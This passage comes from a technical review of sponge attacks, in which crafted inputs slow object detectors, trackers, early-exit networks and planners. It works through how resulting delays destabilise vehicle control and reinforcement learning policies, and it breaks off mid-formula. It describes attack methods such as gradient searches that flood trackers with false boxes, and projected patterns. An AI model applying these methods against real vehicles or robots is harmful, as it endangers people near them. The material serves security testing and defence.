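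The complete attack would also ruin the tracking. Gu and colleagues' survey reports results for SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer, with a different detector and tracker. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to about 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms, while a standard tracking score fell from 57 to 1. A monitor that checks whether the tracks make sense should detect this.

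Ma and colleagues needed to know the detector's weights, but not the details of the tracker, and they left open whether the attack works outside a computer. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested this by using an ordinary projector to cast patterns into driving scenes and filming the scenes from the viewpoint of a moving vehicle. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds, with an average of 1,918 tracks in memory. This is much stronger evidence that someone could deliver the attack through a camera, although the attacker still needs a projector near the vehicle's route and a surface that shows the pattern clearly.

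### Lidar

Lidar sensors measure distance with laser pulses and produce a cloud of points. *SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined which parts of lidar detection take longer on some scenes than on others. Sorting n points into a grid takes time proportional to n, so an attacker would have to add a great many points to slow it. The network does a generally fixed amount of work. NMS again varies most, because it needs many more rounds when boxes are widely scattered than when they overlap.

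Liu and colleagues either moved existing points or added new ones. A gradient search does not work directly on the grid, because each cell is either full or empty and moving a point slightly usually changes nothing. During the search, they replaced this full-or-empty step with a smooth approximation. Their objective rewarded confident boxes that were small and far apart. For added points, they tried many random positions and started from those with the largest gradients.

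They reported significant slowdowns on six common lidar detection systems while keeping the altered point clouds close to the originals. However, they assumed an attacker who can modify the sensor's data after it is collected. Their results therefore demonstrate a weakness in the software, but don't show that someone could exploit it by placing objects or lasers beside the road.

Vehicles that share sensor data by radio can also be attacked through the messages they receive. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, an attack called CP-FREEZER sent crafted messages to a vehicle that combined other vehicles' data with its own. The attack raised processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and succeeded in every trial on a real vehicle testbed.

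### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Many current detectors no longer use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to produce one box per object, and RT-DETR outputs a fixed set of 300 predictions. Phantom Sponges and Overload do not work on these models, so their results mainly apply to machines that run older detectors, such as YOLOv5 or YOLOv8. The tracker that runs after the detector can still do a variable amount of work.

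In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown that remains. For each of the three detectors, they crafted a fixed pattern that produced many false detections, spread out so that they would become separate tracks. They applied the patterns to 593 unseen frames of real driving video and timed everything on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal at every pattern strength. The table gives the combined slowdown of detector and tracker, and the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline.

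| Detector | Tracker | Pixels change by up to 8 of 255 levels | Pixels change by up to 32 of 255 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% late | 6.90×, 62% late |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% late | 13.54×, 100% late |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% late | 3.10×, 0% late |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37×, 0% late | 5.09×, 72% late |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% late | 1.90×, 26% late |
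| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11×, 0% late | 2.19×, 78% late |

None of these systems missed a deadline under the smaller change, which is a common standard for a perturbation that people don't notice. The larger change was a stress test. Another tracker, BoT-SORT, was late on 7% of frames even when the perturbation was too weak to change the running time much. BoT-SORT spends much of its time correcting for camera movement, however many detections there are, so those misses are not evidence that the attack worked.

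Slowing the tracker a lot can have little effect on the system's total time. In one set of tests with RT-DETR, the attack raised the tracker's time from 3.1 to 6.8 ms, a factor of 2.2, but the total time rose by a factor of only 1.22 because the detector took most of it. These totals are for a tracker that starts after the detector finishes. If the two work on successive frames in parallel, the frame rate does not fall until the tracker takes longer than the detector, although each frame's result still arrives later.

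The attack is white-box and digital, and requires someone to alter pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. An attacker with that much access could withhold frames instead, so the attack is mainly useful to someone who wants to stay hidden. The tracker is now the more important stage to test, and crowded scenes are a good place to start. A policy that maps camera images straight to steering commands, with no detector or tracker, avoids this family of attacks.

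### Networks that stop early or skip blocks

Suppose a network with early exits sorts images into ten categories and stops as soon as an intermediate answer gives one category a probability of 0.9. An attacker can use a gradient search to change the image so that every intermediate answer gives each category a probability of about 0.1. No category then reaches 0.9 at any exit, so the network runs to the end.

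At most, this attack can make the network run all its layers. Suppose the full network takes 10 ms and has an exit after each quarter. If 60% of ordinary images leave at the first exit, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and 10% at the end, the average is 4.25 ms. The attack raises the time for every image to 10 ms, which is 4 times as long for the easiest images and about 2.4 times as long on average. It can't make this stage overrun if the designer allowed 10 ms, but a controller designed around the average will act late both under attack and on difficult ordinary images.

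Hong and colleagues' DeepSloth (2021) is the best-known attack on early exits. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, it removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of the exits but also lowered accuracy by 75 to 99%. In one test, Hong and colleagues ran the first part of a network on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent nearly every image to the cloud and raised the average time to about 11 ms, from 0.5 ms on one dataset (a factor of about 22) and 7.4 ms on another (a factor of about 1.5). The paper's headline range of 1.5 to 5 is the ratio of the added delay to the roughly 2 ms that the attacker spends on each image, not a slowdown factor.

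Other networks compute, at each block, whether to run or skip the next part. ILFO (2020), by Haque and colleagues, attacks networks that skip layers. It uses the network's intermediate outputs to estimate how much work an image will cause, then changes the image to increase that estimate. GradAuto (2022) attacks both these networks and ones that skip channels, which are parallel parts of a layer. It adjusts the direction and size of each gradient step to keep the change to the image small. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list both as white-box attacks tested on standard image datasets.

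The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that ILFO restored up to 100% of the operations that the networks normally skip, and that GradAuto restored 100% on average. How much this slows a network depends on how many operations it normally skips. Restoring all of them would multiply the work by 2.5 in a network that skips 60% of its operations, but by only 1.25 in one that skips 20%. These figures count operations, and running time may increase by less.

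More recent attacks target the same kind of decision elsewhere. GateDrain (2026), which the survey also describes, attacks a system in which a device handles easy images itself and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Small changes to the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to nearly 100%. In a simulated case study, the resulting queue made the slowest 1% of other users' requests take about ten times as long. A robot that relies on a remote model for difficult scenes could face a similar queue as well as network delay.

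DeepPerform uses similar methods for testing before deployment. It trains a second network, called a generator, to produce inputs that push the model under test close to its highest running time or energy use. This can reveal inputs that take more time or energy than any in a collection of ordinary images, but it can't prove that no worse input exists. For a network with early exits, testers can measure the maximum more simply by switching the exits off and timing the full network. A generator is more useful when the design sets no clear maximum, or when the tester wants to know how easily an input can reach the maximum.

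### Planners that search or optimise

Some agents use tree search to look ahead before they act. The planner uses a learned policy to find promising actions and a model to simulate many possible futures, then chooses an action. Other controllers use an iterative optimiser, which starts from a rough plan and improves it in steps until the improvements become very small.

A planner that runs until it finds a good enough plan can miss its deadline. Most real-time designs would therefore limit it, and the type of limit determines what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a tree search is limited to 20 ms and each simulation takes 0.1 ms, so it completes 200 simulations. If false obstacles make each simulation take 0.4 ms, it completes 50. The action still arrives on time, but it is based on a quarter of the usual simulations.

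If the developer instead fixes the number of simulations at 200, the same obstacles raise the time to 80 ms. If each simulation also takes a fixed amount of time, the attacker can't add delay but can still make 200 simulations insufficient. For example, 200 simulations can cover every four-step sequence when there are three reasonable actions at each step, but not every two-step sequence when there are 20.

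Optimisers behave similarly. Suppose an optimiser must reduce an error from 1 to below 0.001. If each iteration halves the error, it needs 10 iterations. If a difficult input makes each iteration remove only 10% of the error, it needs 66. A limit of 20 iterations keeps the controller on time but leaves an error of about 0.12, more than a hundred times the target. In both kinds of planner, a limit keeps the attack from delaying the controller, but the attack then makes the plan worse, which a test of running time alone would not detect.

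The experiments on perception and adaptive networks do not show that an attacker can slow a planner through its sensors. Chen and colleagues suggested that false objects could also slow collision-avoidance software that predicts a path for each object, but they did not test this. AntiNODE (2023) is a closer parallel. It attacks neural ordinary differential equations, networks that use a numerical solver and take more steps when the calculation is difficult. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, its inputs took 4.35 times as long to process as ordinary ones. However, a planner's optimiser solves a different problem, usually from a short list of positions and speeds that an attacker can influence only indirectly.

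A tester can add false obstacles to a planner's input and record how many simulations or iterations it completes before its time limit. The tester should also run the same planner on the same input with far more time and compare the two plans. If they differ greatly in expected reward or in distance from obstacles, the planner is stopping on time but without having had enough time to plan well.

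## Working out what a delay does to control

To work out whether slowing one component will make the controller act late, a tester needs the component's normal running time, t, and the slack in the whole loop, s. If the stages run one after another, slowing one of them by a factor A adds (A − 1)t to the total. The controller misses its deadline when this exceeds s, which is the same as

A > 1 + s/t.

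Suppose a second version of the corridor vehicle has a tracker and a much smaller policy network. Its control period is still 50 ms, but the computation now takes 32.5 ms, which leaves 17.5 ms of slack.

| Stage | Normal time | Action is late above a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image preparation | 5 ms | 4.5 |
| Detector network | 19 ms | 1.9 |
| Non-maximum suppression | 2 ms | 9.75 |
| Tracking | 4 ms | 5.4 |
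| Policy network | 0.5 ms | 36 |
| Sending the command | 2 ms | 9.75 |

A stage's vulnerability depends on both how much it must slow to make the vehicle late and how much an attacker can slow it. The detector network would only have to take about twice as long, but it does the same work on every image of a given size. The policy network would have to slow 36-fold, far more than an attacker can achieve by removing zeros. Suppression is more vulnerable, because Shapira and colleagues' strongest pattern slowed it by a factor of about 17, which would make this vehicle late if the factor were the same on its hardware. Their gentler pattern slowed it by a factor of 5.9, which would not make the vehicle late on its own but would use up 9.8 ms of the slack. The same false boxes also reach the tracker, which would then need to slow by a factor of only 2.9 to make the vehicle late.

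Gu and colleagues write the same condition in terms of each stage's share of the total time. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time T, slowing it by a factor of A slows the whole pipeline by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1), and the controller misses a deadline D when A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f. This is why SlowTrack could slow tracking about 454-fold on average but the whole camera pipeline only about 28-fold, because tracking normally took roughly 6% of the time.

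The calculation changes if stages run in parallel. Suppose the vehicle also has a lidar stage that takes 8 ms and runs alongside the 19 ms detector network. The lidar stage can take 11 ms longer before it delays anything, and another 17.5 ms before the action is late, so its threshold is 1 + 28.5/8, or about 4.6. Slack also varies from scene to scene. If a crowded corridor already takes 42 ms to process, only 8 ms remains instead of 17.5 ms, so an attacker who waits for a crowd needs to add less than half as much delay.

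Some systems choose between several models while they run, and an attacker may be able to influence the choice. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called AESOP increased the number of operations 2,407-fold by steering inputs onto a path that requires more computation, compared with 117-fold from attacking the most vulnerable single model. A tester should therefore apply the formula to every path, not only the usual one.

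### How delay reaches later inputs

The original corridor vehicle needs 30 ms for an ordinary frame. Suppose an attacker makes 20 consecutive frames take 80 ms each, and the software processes frames in order of arrival. The camera delivers the 20 frames in 1,000 ms, but processing them takes 1,600 ms, so 600 ms of work is left when the first ordinary frame arrives. Each ordinary frame takes 30 ms of a 50 ms period, so the backlog shrinks by 20 ms per frame. Clearing the backlog takes 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds, and the actions for 29 of those frames are late.

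In general, if frames arrive every P and n slow frames each take time a, they leave a backlog of n(a − P). If ordinary frames take time c, the controller needs n(a − P)/(P − c) of them to catch up, so it recovers slowly when its slack, P − c, is small. If ordinary frames took 45 ms, the same backlog would take 120 frames, or 6 seconds, to clear.

If the software always takes the newest frame instead, the vehicle gets a new action every 80 ms under the same attack, and each action comes 80 to 120 ms after its frame. The delay doesn't grow as the attack continues, because a frame waits at most one period before processing starts. No design can remove the computation time. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a framework for robot control, states that if computing an action takes δ, the action at time t cannot depend on observations later than t − δ.

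Ordinarily, the vehicle reacts within 80 ms to a person who steps out, because the next frame arrives within 50 ms and takes 30 ms to process. During the attack, the reaction can take up to 700 ms if frames queue, or up to 200 ms if the software takes the newest frame. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle can travel up to 1.24 metres further before reacting if frames queue, and up to 0.24 metres further if they don't.

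Discarding frames doesn't clear a component's memory. A tracker full of false tracks stays slow until it deletes them, so its recovery time depends on how long it keeps lost tracks. The queue may also form on a shared computer elsewhere, as in the GateDrain attack on a cloud service. Gu and colleagues report that the attack little more than doubled demand, but this was enough to create a queue because the service was already close to capacity.

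### When a late action makes control unstable

Multiplying speed by delay gives a reasonable estimate of the error as long as the vehicle still corrects itself. Delay can also turn a good correction into a harmful one. Let x(t) be the vehicle's distance from the centre of the corridor at step t, in centimetres, and let u(t) be the steering correction. Suppose that

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

so the error grows by 20% per step if the vehicle does nothing. With the rule u(t) = −1.2x(t), the vehicle is back in the centre after one step.

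If each correction arrives one step late, then u(t) = −1.2x(t−1), and the vehicle follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1.2x(t−1). Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − 1.2z + 1.2 = 0. The error dies out only if both roots have a magnitude below 1. The roots are 0.6 ± 0.917i, and each has a magnitude of √1.2, or about 1.095. The vehicle therefore swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 9.5% per step.

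A gentler rule, u = −0.36x, works with or without the delay. The root is 0.84 without the delay, and both roots are 0.6 with it. In the table, each case starts 10 cm from the centre, and the delayed controllers do nothing in the first step.

| Correction | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | x(4) | x(7) | x(10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.2x, on time | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
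| −1.2x, one step late | 10 | 12 | 2.4 | −11.5 | −16.7 | 22.6 | −29.6 |
| −0.36x, on time | 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| −0.36x, one step late | 10 | 12 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The multiplier in the rule, 1.2 or 0.36, is called the gain. Without delay, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 is stable. The upper limit falls to 1 with a delay of one step, 0.57 with two, 0.37 with three and 0.27 with four. With a constant delay of five steps or more, no gain is stable. The gentle rule, with its gain of 0.36, is therefore stable with a delay of three steps but not four, though it corrects more slowly when there is no delay.

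A controller that stores its own commands can do better. It can calculate the present position as 1.2x(t−1) + u(t−1) and correct that instead of the old observation. With a delay of exactly one step, this brings the vehicle to the centre in two steps. But if the observation is two steps old and the controller still compensates for one, the error grows by about 54% per step, which is worse than the 24% for the strong rule without any prediction.

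#### Occasional misses

An attacker may delay only some actions. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) analyses controllers that reuse the last command when a new one misses its deadline. Suppose the corridor vehicle uses the strong rule, but repeats its last command when a new one is late and discards the late one. From 10 cm off course, an on-time command of −12 brings it to the centre. If the next action misses its deadline, the motors apply −12 again and the vehicle ends up 12 cm off on the other side.

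If every second action is late, the error grows by a factor of 1.2 every two steps. If two on-time actions alternate with two late ones, the vehicle settles. The first on-time action returns it to the centre, the second sets the command to zero, and repeating that command when the next two are late does no harm. Half the actions are late in both cases, so the miss rate alone does not determine whether the vehicle is stable.

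Control engineers handle this by adding past commands to the system's state, as in *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020). Each step then multiplies that state by a matrix that depends on how late the command is. For a known, repeating pattern of misses, they check that the eigenvalues, which play the same role as the roots above, have magnitudes below 1.

An attacker doesn't have to follow a known pattern. *SparseJSR* (2020) presents a method for bounding the fastest possible growth over every allowed sequence of on-time and late actions if consecutive misses are limited. Its tests use randomly generated control systems with up to 110 state variables and at most four misses in a row. For the gentle rule in the corridor, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The vehicle is stable under any pattern with at most five consecutive misses, but the error grows if six misses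 follow every on-time action.

These tests apply to linear systems, and a vehicle with a neural network policy is usually nonlinear. It may recover from small errors but not from large ones. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) points out that skipped control steps can push such a system out of the region from which it recovers, so the set of safe starting positions shrinks. An assessor can use the linear calculation to identify the delays that deserve attention, but should then test the actual policy.

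A delay shorter than the control period disrupted one robot policy trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that acts every 100 ms, with about 30 ms of sensor delay, 5 ms of processing and 5 ms for the policy network. The robot moved smoothly with this total delay of 40 ms. When the researchers raised the network's time to 60 ms, the robot jittered and its performance fell substantially, though they give no figures for the drop. If the other delays stayed the same, the total was 95 ms, so a check that only compared the delay with the 100 ms period would have missed the problem.

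### Simulators that wait

Most tests of learned policies cannot reveal any of these effects, because the usual programming interface for reinforcement learning makes the simulator wait for each action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) call this turn-based interaction in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative, in which the simulator runs in its own process, at its own speed, and follows a default behaviour, such as doing nothing or repeating the last action, whenever the agent has no action ready. The choice of default can change the result of a test, so the tester should use the same one as the real machine.

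If the test computer is faster than the vehicle's, running the simulator in real time will understate the delay. The tester can instead measure latencies on the vehicle's computer and insert them into the simulation, rounded up to whole simulation steps. With 50 ms steps, latencies of 30 and 49 ms both round up to one step, so the simulation doesn't show a slowdown from 30 to 49 ms. Using 10 ms steps would preserve the difference, because the latencies would round up to three and five steps.

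Even a simulator that doesn't wait for the agent can make delay look harmless if the simulator is perfectly predictable, because an agent that knows an old state and every command since then can, in principle, calculate the present state exactly. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, noticed this problem in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard tasks in which simulated bodies learn to run and walk. They added 5% noise to the actions to make old information less useful.

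### Learning to act under delay

Ramstedt and Pal gave the agent exactly one step to choose each action. The previous action takes effect during that step, so they added it to the policy's input, as in the prediction example above. They showed that this setup is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary problem with a constant delay of one step.

They then tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a second network that estimates future reward. SAC did worse in real time than in the turn-based version, where the simulator waits for each action. Their modified algorithm, RTAC, accounts for the fact that a new action cannot affect the current step. In real time, it learned faster than SAC and reached higher rewards. On four of six MuJoCo tasks, RTAC in real time even beat turn-based SAC, although part of that advantage may come from using a single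 network for both the policy and the reward estimates.

Real delays vary, so Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, gave the policy an old observation, its last K actions, and the measured delays of the observation and of recent actions. K is the longest total delay that the designer allows for, in steps. On their simplest task, even with a constant delay of one step, SAC could learn when it was given the past actions, but its results were close to random without them.

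Their algorithm, DCAC, also corrects the stored experience from which the agent learns. If the total delay is five steps, a new action cannot affect the observations that arrive over the next few steps, so DCAC can replace the old actions in memory with those the current policy would choose, without making the stored observations wrong. This lets it estimate rewards over several steps. DCAC did much better than SAC, both with a constant delay of five steps and with delays recorded over Wi-Fi between a computer and a flying robot. No algorithm they tested could learn the task with Ant, a four-legged body, under the Wi-Fi delays.

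Some of the recorded Wi-Fi delays lasted as long as a second. The researchers treated delays above 80 ms as 80 ms. This had no visible effect on performance, because a newer message had nearly always replaced one that old. They recommended discarding observations older than K steps and adding a procedure for the "unlikely edge-case" of more than K such observations in a row. A sustained sponge attack could make this case common.

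#### Large networks and parallel computation

Riemer and colleagues studied policies that take longer than one step to run. They divided the reward that a real-time agent loses into three parts: losses from learning, from inaction between decisions, and from acting on old information. In the worst case, the third loss per decision is at least proportional to

1 − pᵏ,

where k is the number of steps that the computation takes. To find p, one takes the probability of the likeliest next state in every situation and picks the lowest. If p is 0.9, the expression is 0.10 for one step, 0.34 for four and 0.65 for ten. If the world is perfectly predictable, p is 1 and nothing is lost.

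Running several copies of the policy in parallel, with staggered starting times, reduced the inaction. If a network takes 200 ms and the period is 50 ms, four copies can together deliver an action in every period, though each action is based on an observation that is 200 ms old. In a real-time version of Tetris, agents with a single copy did no better than chance with 1 million or more parameters, while staggered agents performed much better even with about a billion. In the Atari game Boxing, where the opponent is unpredictable, the larger networks could not maintain human-level performance. In Krull, which is more predictable, they exceeded it despite the delay.

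In the version of the method that Riemer and colleagues used in these games, every copy waits until the longest computation time seen so far has passed, which keeps the actions evenly spaced. This maximum never falls, so a single sponge example could slow the controller until someone restarted it. For example, if one input made the 200 ms network take 500 ms, every later action would be based on an observation at least ten steps old, and the four copies would deliver an action only every 125 ms. Riemer and colleagues did not test this, and they left policies whose computation time depends on the state to future work. Their second version uses the average time instead, so a single slow input would have less effect, but the actions are less evenly spaced.

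*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) runs the layers of one network in parallel, each on a different observation. If every layer takes time δ, information still needs Nδ to pass through N layers. The paper adds shortcuts that carry recent information past some layers, so the agent can react quickly while the full network refines its response to older observations. On a scale where 1 is the score of ordinary training without delay, the best types of shortcut averaged 0.79 on four MuJoCo tasks, 0.52 on a set of small Atari-like games and 0.96 on two simple maze tasks.

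Results varied widely around the average. The one-legged Hopper's score did not fall at any of the delays tested. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, scored about 7,900 with a delay of one step per layer, against 11,700 without delay. Doubling the frequency of observations raised its score to 87% of normal. Anokin and colleagues assumed that each layer always takes the same time.

#### Delay that the agent cannot see in advance

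An agent can measure the age of an observation before it starts to compute, but it can't measure in advance how long it will take to compute and deliver the action. A common solution is to hold every action until the longest expected delay has passed, so that the delay is always the same. *SmoothRL* (2026) uses a similar latency budget for large robot policies and waits out any time left over. Holding actions makes it predictable when they will take effect, but the agent always reacts as slowly as in the worst case.

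Wikman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. Their agent sends a grid of actions, with one row for each possible delay. A buffer next to the motors measures the delay when the grid arrives and uses the matching row. If no new grid arrives in the following steps, the buffer uses the remaining actions in that row. To choose good actions, the algorithm, called ACDA, must predict which earlier actions will have taken effect by the time the grid arrives, and it assumes that they all had the same delay as the present one.

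These are the highest average rewards that the algorithms reached with delays recorded over Wi-Fi in a university library. BPQL and VDPO are designed for a constant delay, so they had to act under the longest delay throughout.

| Task | SAC | DCAC | BPQL | VDPO | ACDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 168 | 983 | 2,423 | 2,347 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 266 | 939 | 1,008 | 5,606 |
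| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 1,040 | 3,209 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 40 | 2,825 | 1,797 | 3,203 |
| Walker2d | 514 | 232 | 995 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

ACDA's advantage shrank when Wikman and colleagues let the constant-delay methods assume a shorter delay. Across all the assumptions they tried, ACDA did best in 15 of 25 combinations of task and delay. DCAC, which had done well on Wi-Fi delays in 2020, did worse here than plain SAC on four of the five tasks. The experiments differ in several ways, including the added noise, but the result suggests that a method that works under one pattern of delay may not work under another.

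Developers of larger robot models face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning to improve an already trained policy. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) reports that a standard method for this did not work well when the robot kept moving during the computation, and had to be adapted to the delay. How a system schedules its computation can matter as much as the model. *VLALagBench* (2026) tests models that turn images and instructions into actions. One model's success on a task with a moving target rose from 57% to 92% at the same 200 ms latency when the robot no longer paused to compute.

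### Delay chosen by an adversary

None of this section's papers on learning under delay tests a reinforcement learning policy against delays that an adversary chose to make the policy's actions fail. There are good reasons to doubt that training on ordinary delays would be enough to protect a policy against such an attack.

Ordinary training optimizes average reward over the delays that occur, while an attacker looks for the worst pattern available. If the corridor vehicle with the strong rule misses every tenth deadline out of 100, it returns to the centre almost at once and stays there. An attacker could cause the same 10 misses by waiting until something pushes the vehicle 10 cm off course and then delaying every second action for 20 steps. The error would then reach 62 cm. A policy could score well under random delay and still fail under the second pattern, because that pattern would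 almost never occur in training.

The delay in a sponge attack also depends on what the camera sees. Wikman and colleagues assume for simplicity that delay is independent of the controlled system's state and the actions sent, but they note that their mathematical description can be extended to delays that depend on the previous state. An attacker might slow the computation only when a person is close to the vehicle, when old information does the most harm. Sudden changes in delay also make their algorithm's guess about earlier actions less accurate. Occasional spikes did little damage in their tests, but an attacker could cause them repeatedly. If a delay is longer than the grid of actions allows for, the buffer discards the grid.

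Training should still help if the attack slows the detector and each observation carries a time stamp. A policy like that of Ramstedt and colleagues then receives the observation's age before it acts, so it may respond correctly if the delay is within the range it was trained on. If the attack slows the policy network itself, the policy doesn't receive this information in time.

Another option is to train against the worst case. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes methods that train policies under adversarial disturbances and suggests treating delay as one more kind of uncertainty. It also notes that most of these methods were not originally developed for communication delays. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) comes closer by testing a robot policy under delays that fluctuate rapidly or have "adversarially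 spiky" patterns. However, that policy learned from demonstrations, and the experimenters set the spiky patterns rather than optimising them against the policy as an attacker might.

In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied an adversary who delays rewards during training, so the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Even simple versions of the attack were very effective at lowering the agent's reward. A defence they examined did not stop attacks that delayed the rewards but kept them in order. This is evidence that deliberate delay can seriously damage an algorithm that assumes perfect timing, but they didn't measure the effect of late actions.

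A tester could measure that effect in a simulator that keeps running while the policy computes. The tester would first find the longest delay an attacker can cause on the real hardware, then compare two sets of runs with the same number of late actions and the same maximum delay. One set would place the delays at random, and the other would use a search program to place them so that they minimise the reward. The gap between the two scores would show how much the random test overstates the policy's safety. Repeating the comparison with a policy trained on random delays would show whether that training narrows the gap.

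## What is known about slowing reinforcement learning agents

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a sponge example slowing a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In early December 2026, two searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and one search of the wider web found none. The searches didn't cover news reports and may have missed work that uses unfamiliar terms. Gu and colleagues list five other names for latency attacks, including "efficiency-degradation attack".

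Surveys of slow inputs also list no attacks on reinforcement learning policies. Gu and colleagues include none in their tables comparing representative attacks, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues assign all 25 attacks they list to computer vision or language processing. As mentioned earlier, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues say this explicitly in the current version of their survey.

### What surveys of attacks on agents cover

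In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis and colleagues sort the attack goals in more than 50 papers by the property the attacker violates and by whether the attacker can alter the training data. They list no availability attacks that work without access to training. Attackers without that access can still do serious harm, such as making an agent choose the actions that earn the least reward, but the survey classifies this as an integrity violation.

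Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on agents that have finished training, with an emphasis on systems of several agents. They started with 350 papers, kept 57, and found five routes of attack:

- changing the agent's action after it has chosen one
- changing its observation
- altering messages between agents
- sending harmful messages from an agent that the attacker controls
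- behaving in the shared environment in a way that misleads the victim

None of these routes is defined by computing time, but that is weak evidence that nobody had tried to slow an agent. Standen and colleagues defined an attack as something that makes the agent take irrational or self-defeating actions, so they would have excluded a sponge example that left the action unchanged. A sponge example could also use one of the five routes, because it changes the observation.

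*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work published mainly between 2021 and 2025. It sorts attacks by whether they disturb the state, action, reward or model, and its summary table lists 24 papers. None of the attacks is designed to increase computing time. The reward-delay attack by Sarkar and colleagues comes closest in name, but it makes an agent learn badly and doesn't slow its decisions.

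### Experiments that come close

Recent attacks on agents still mostly aim to cause wrong actions. For example, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks that mislead the agent into poor or unsafe actions. It criticises earlier methods because each change to the observation is too weakly connected to the previous ones.

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) is closer to the subject because its attacker blocks control updates. However, reinforcement learning trains the attacker, not the controller. The controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, which calculates its corrections from a mathematical model of the machine. The experiments used a simulated pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that moves in two dimensions.

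A simple attacker blocked every update from the start of the run. The table shows how many updates this attacker and the learned attacker each had to block to crash 95% of runs.

| System | Time between updates | Simple attacker | Learned attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 50 ms | 30 updates (1.5 s) | 34 updates |
| Cart and pole | 40 ms | 30 updates (1.2 s) | 35 updates |
| Drone | 40 ms | More than 80 updates (3.2 s) | 31 updates |

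Learning when to block updates gave the attacker a clear advantage only on the drone, which it crashed in every run. There, it typically waited for one update and often split its blocking into two periods. This is evidence that the timing of missed updates can matter as well as their number.

The results also suggest roughly how much disruption a sponge attack might need. These systems survived without new commands for about a second, whereas the known attacks on image networks would add a few milliseconds to the corridor vehicle's policy. The experiments don't show how much delay is safe for a learned policy, because a less stable machine could fail sooner and a late command has a different effect from a missing one.

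### A citation that does not support the claim

*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) could give the impression that the missing experiment exists. It states twice that the threat of sponge attacks extends to reinforcement learning. Both times it cites *Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) and describes that work as showing that sponge samples delay time-critical decisions in autonomous systems.

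Schoof and colleagues tested four sizes of the object detector YOLOv5 on images from a driving dataset. They cite autonomous driving as a reason to care about delay, but they did not measure any driving decisions. They also did not test an agent or a policy, and their paper never mentions reinforcement learning.

Schoof and colleagues extended the attack by Shapira and colleagues on non-maximum suppression. They directly reduced the average overlap between all pairs of candidate boxes instead of shrinking the boxes, and returned to the original method when calculating the overlap needed too much memory.

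They report that suppression time could rise by 550% on the small version of YOLOv5. In the setting behind this figure, it rose from 0.8 to 5.2 ms, but total detection time rose only from 9.5 to 14.2 ms, a factor of 1.5. They also describe the new attack as up to 550% more effective than the original, but that comparison appears to use the same setting, in which the original attack had no effect. With each attack at its strongest on this model, suppression took 7.5 ms under the original attack and 7.2 ms under the new one. The new attack's advantage was that the detector still found 51% of the original objects, compared with 40% under the original attack.

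Total detection time on this model rose by a factor of about 1.7 at most. If the corridor vehicle's 18 ms detection stage slowed by the same factor, the vehicle would still act on time. The paper therefore supports a claim about one detector that might supply information to an agent, but not about the agent's policy.

Hasan and colleagues' own experiments don't fill the gap either. They attacked networks that recognise human activities from wearable sensors but don't control anything. They tampered with the networks' training and assumed that the attacker has no access to the finished model's inputs.

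### The attack objective for a policy

Existing attacks on actions provide most of the mathematics for a sponge attack on a policy. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker adds a change δₜ to the observation oₜ at each step. No number in the observation may change by more than ε, and the physical state of the robot stays the same until it acts. That attacker looks for a harmful action. A sponge attacker would instead solve this problem:

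maximise C(oₜ + δₜ)

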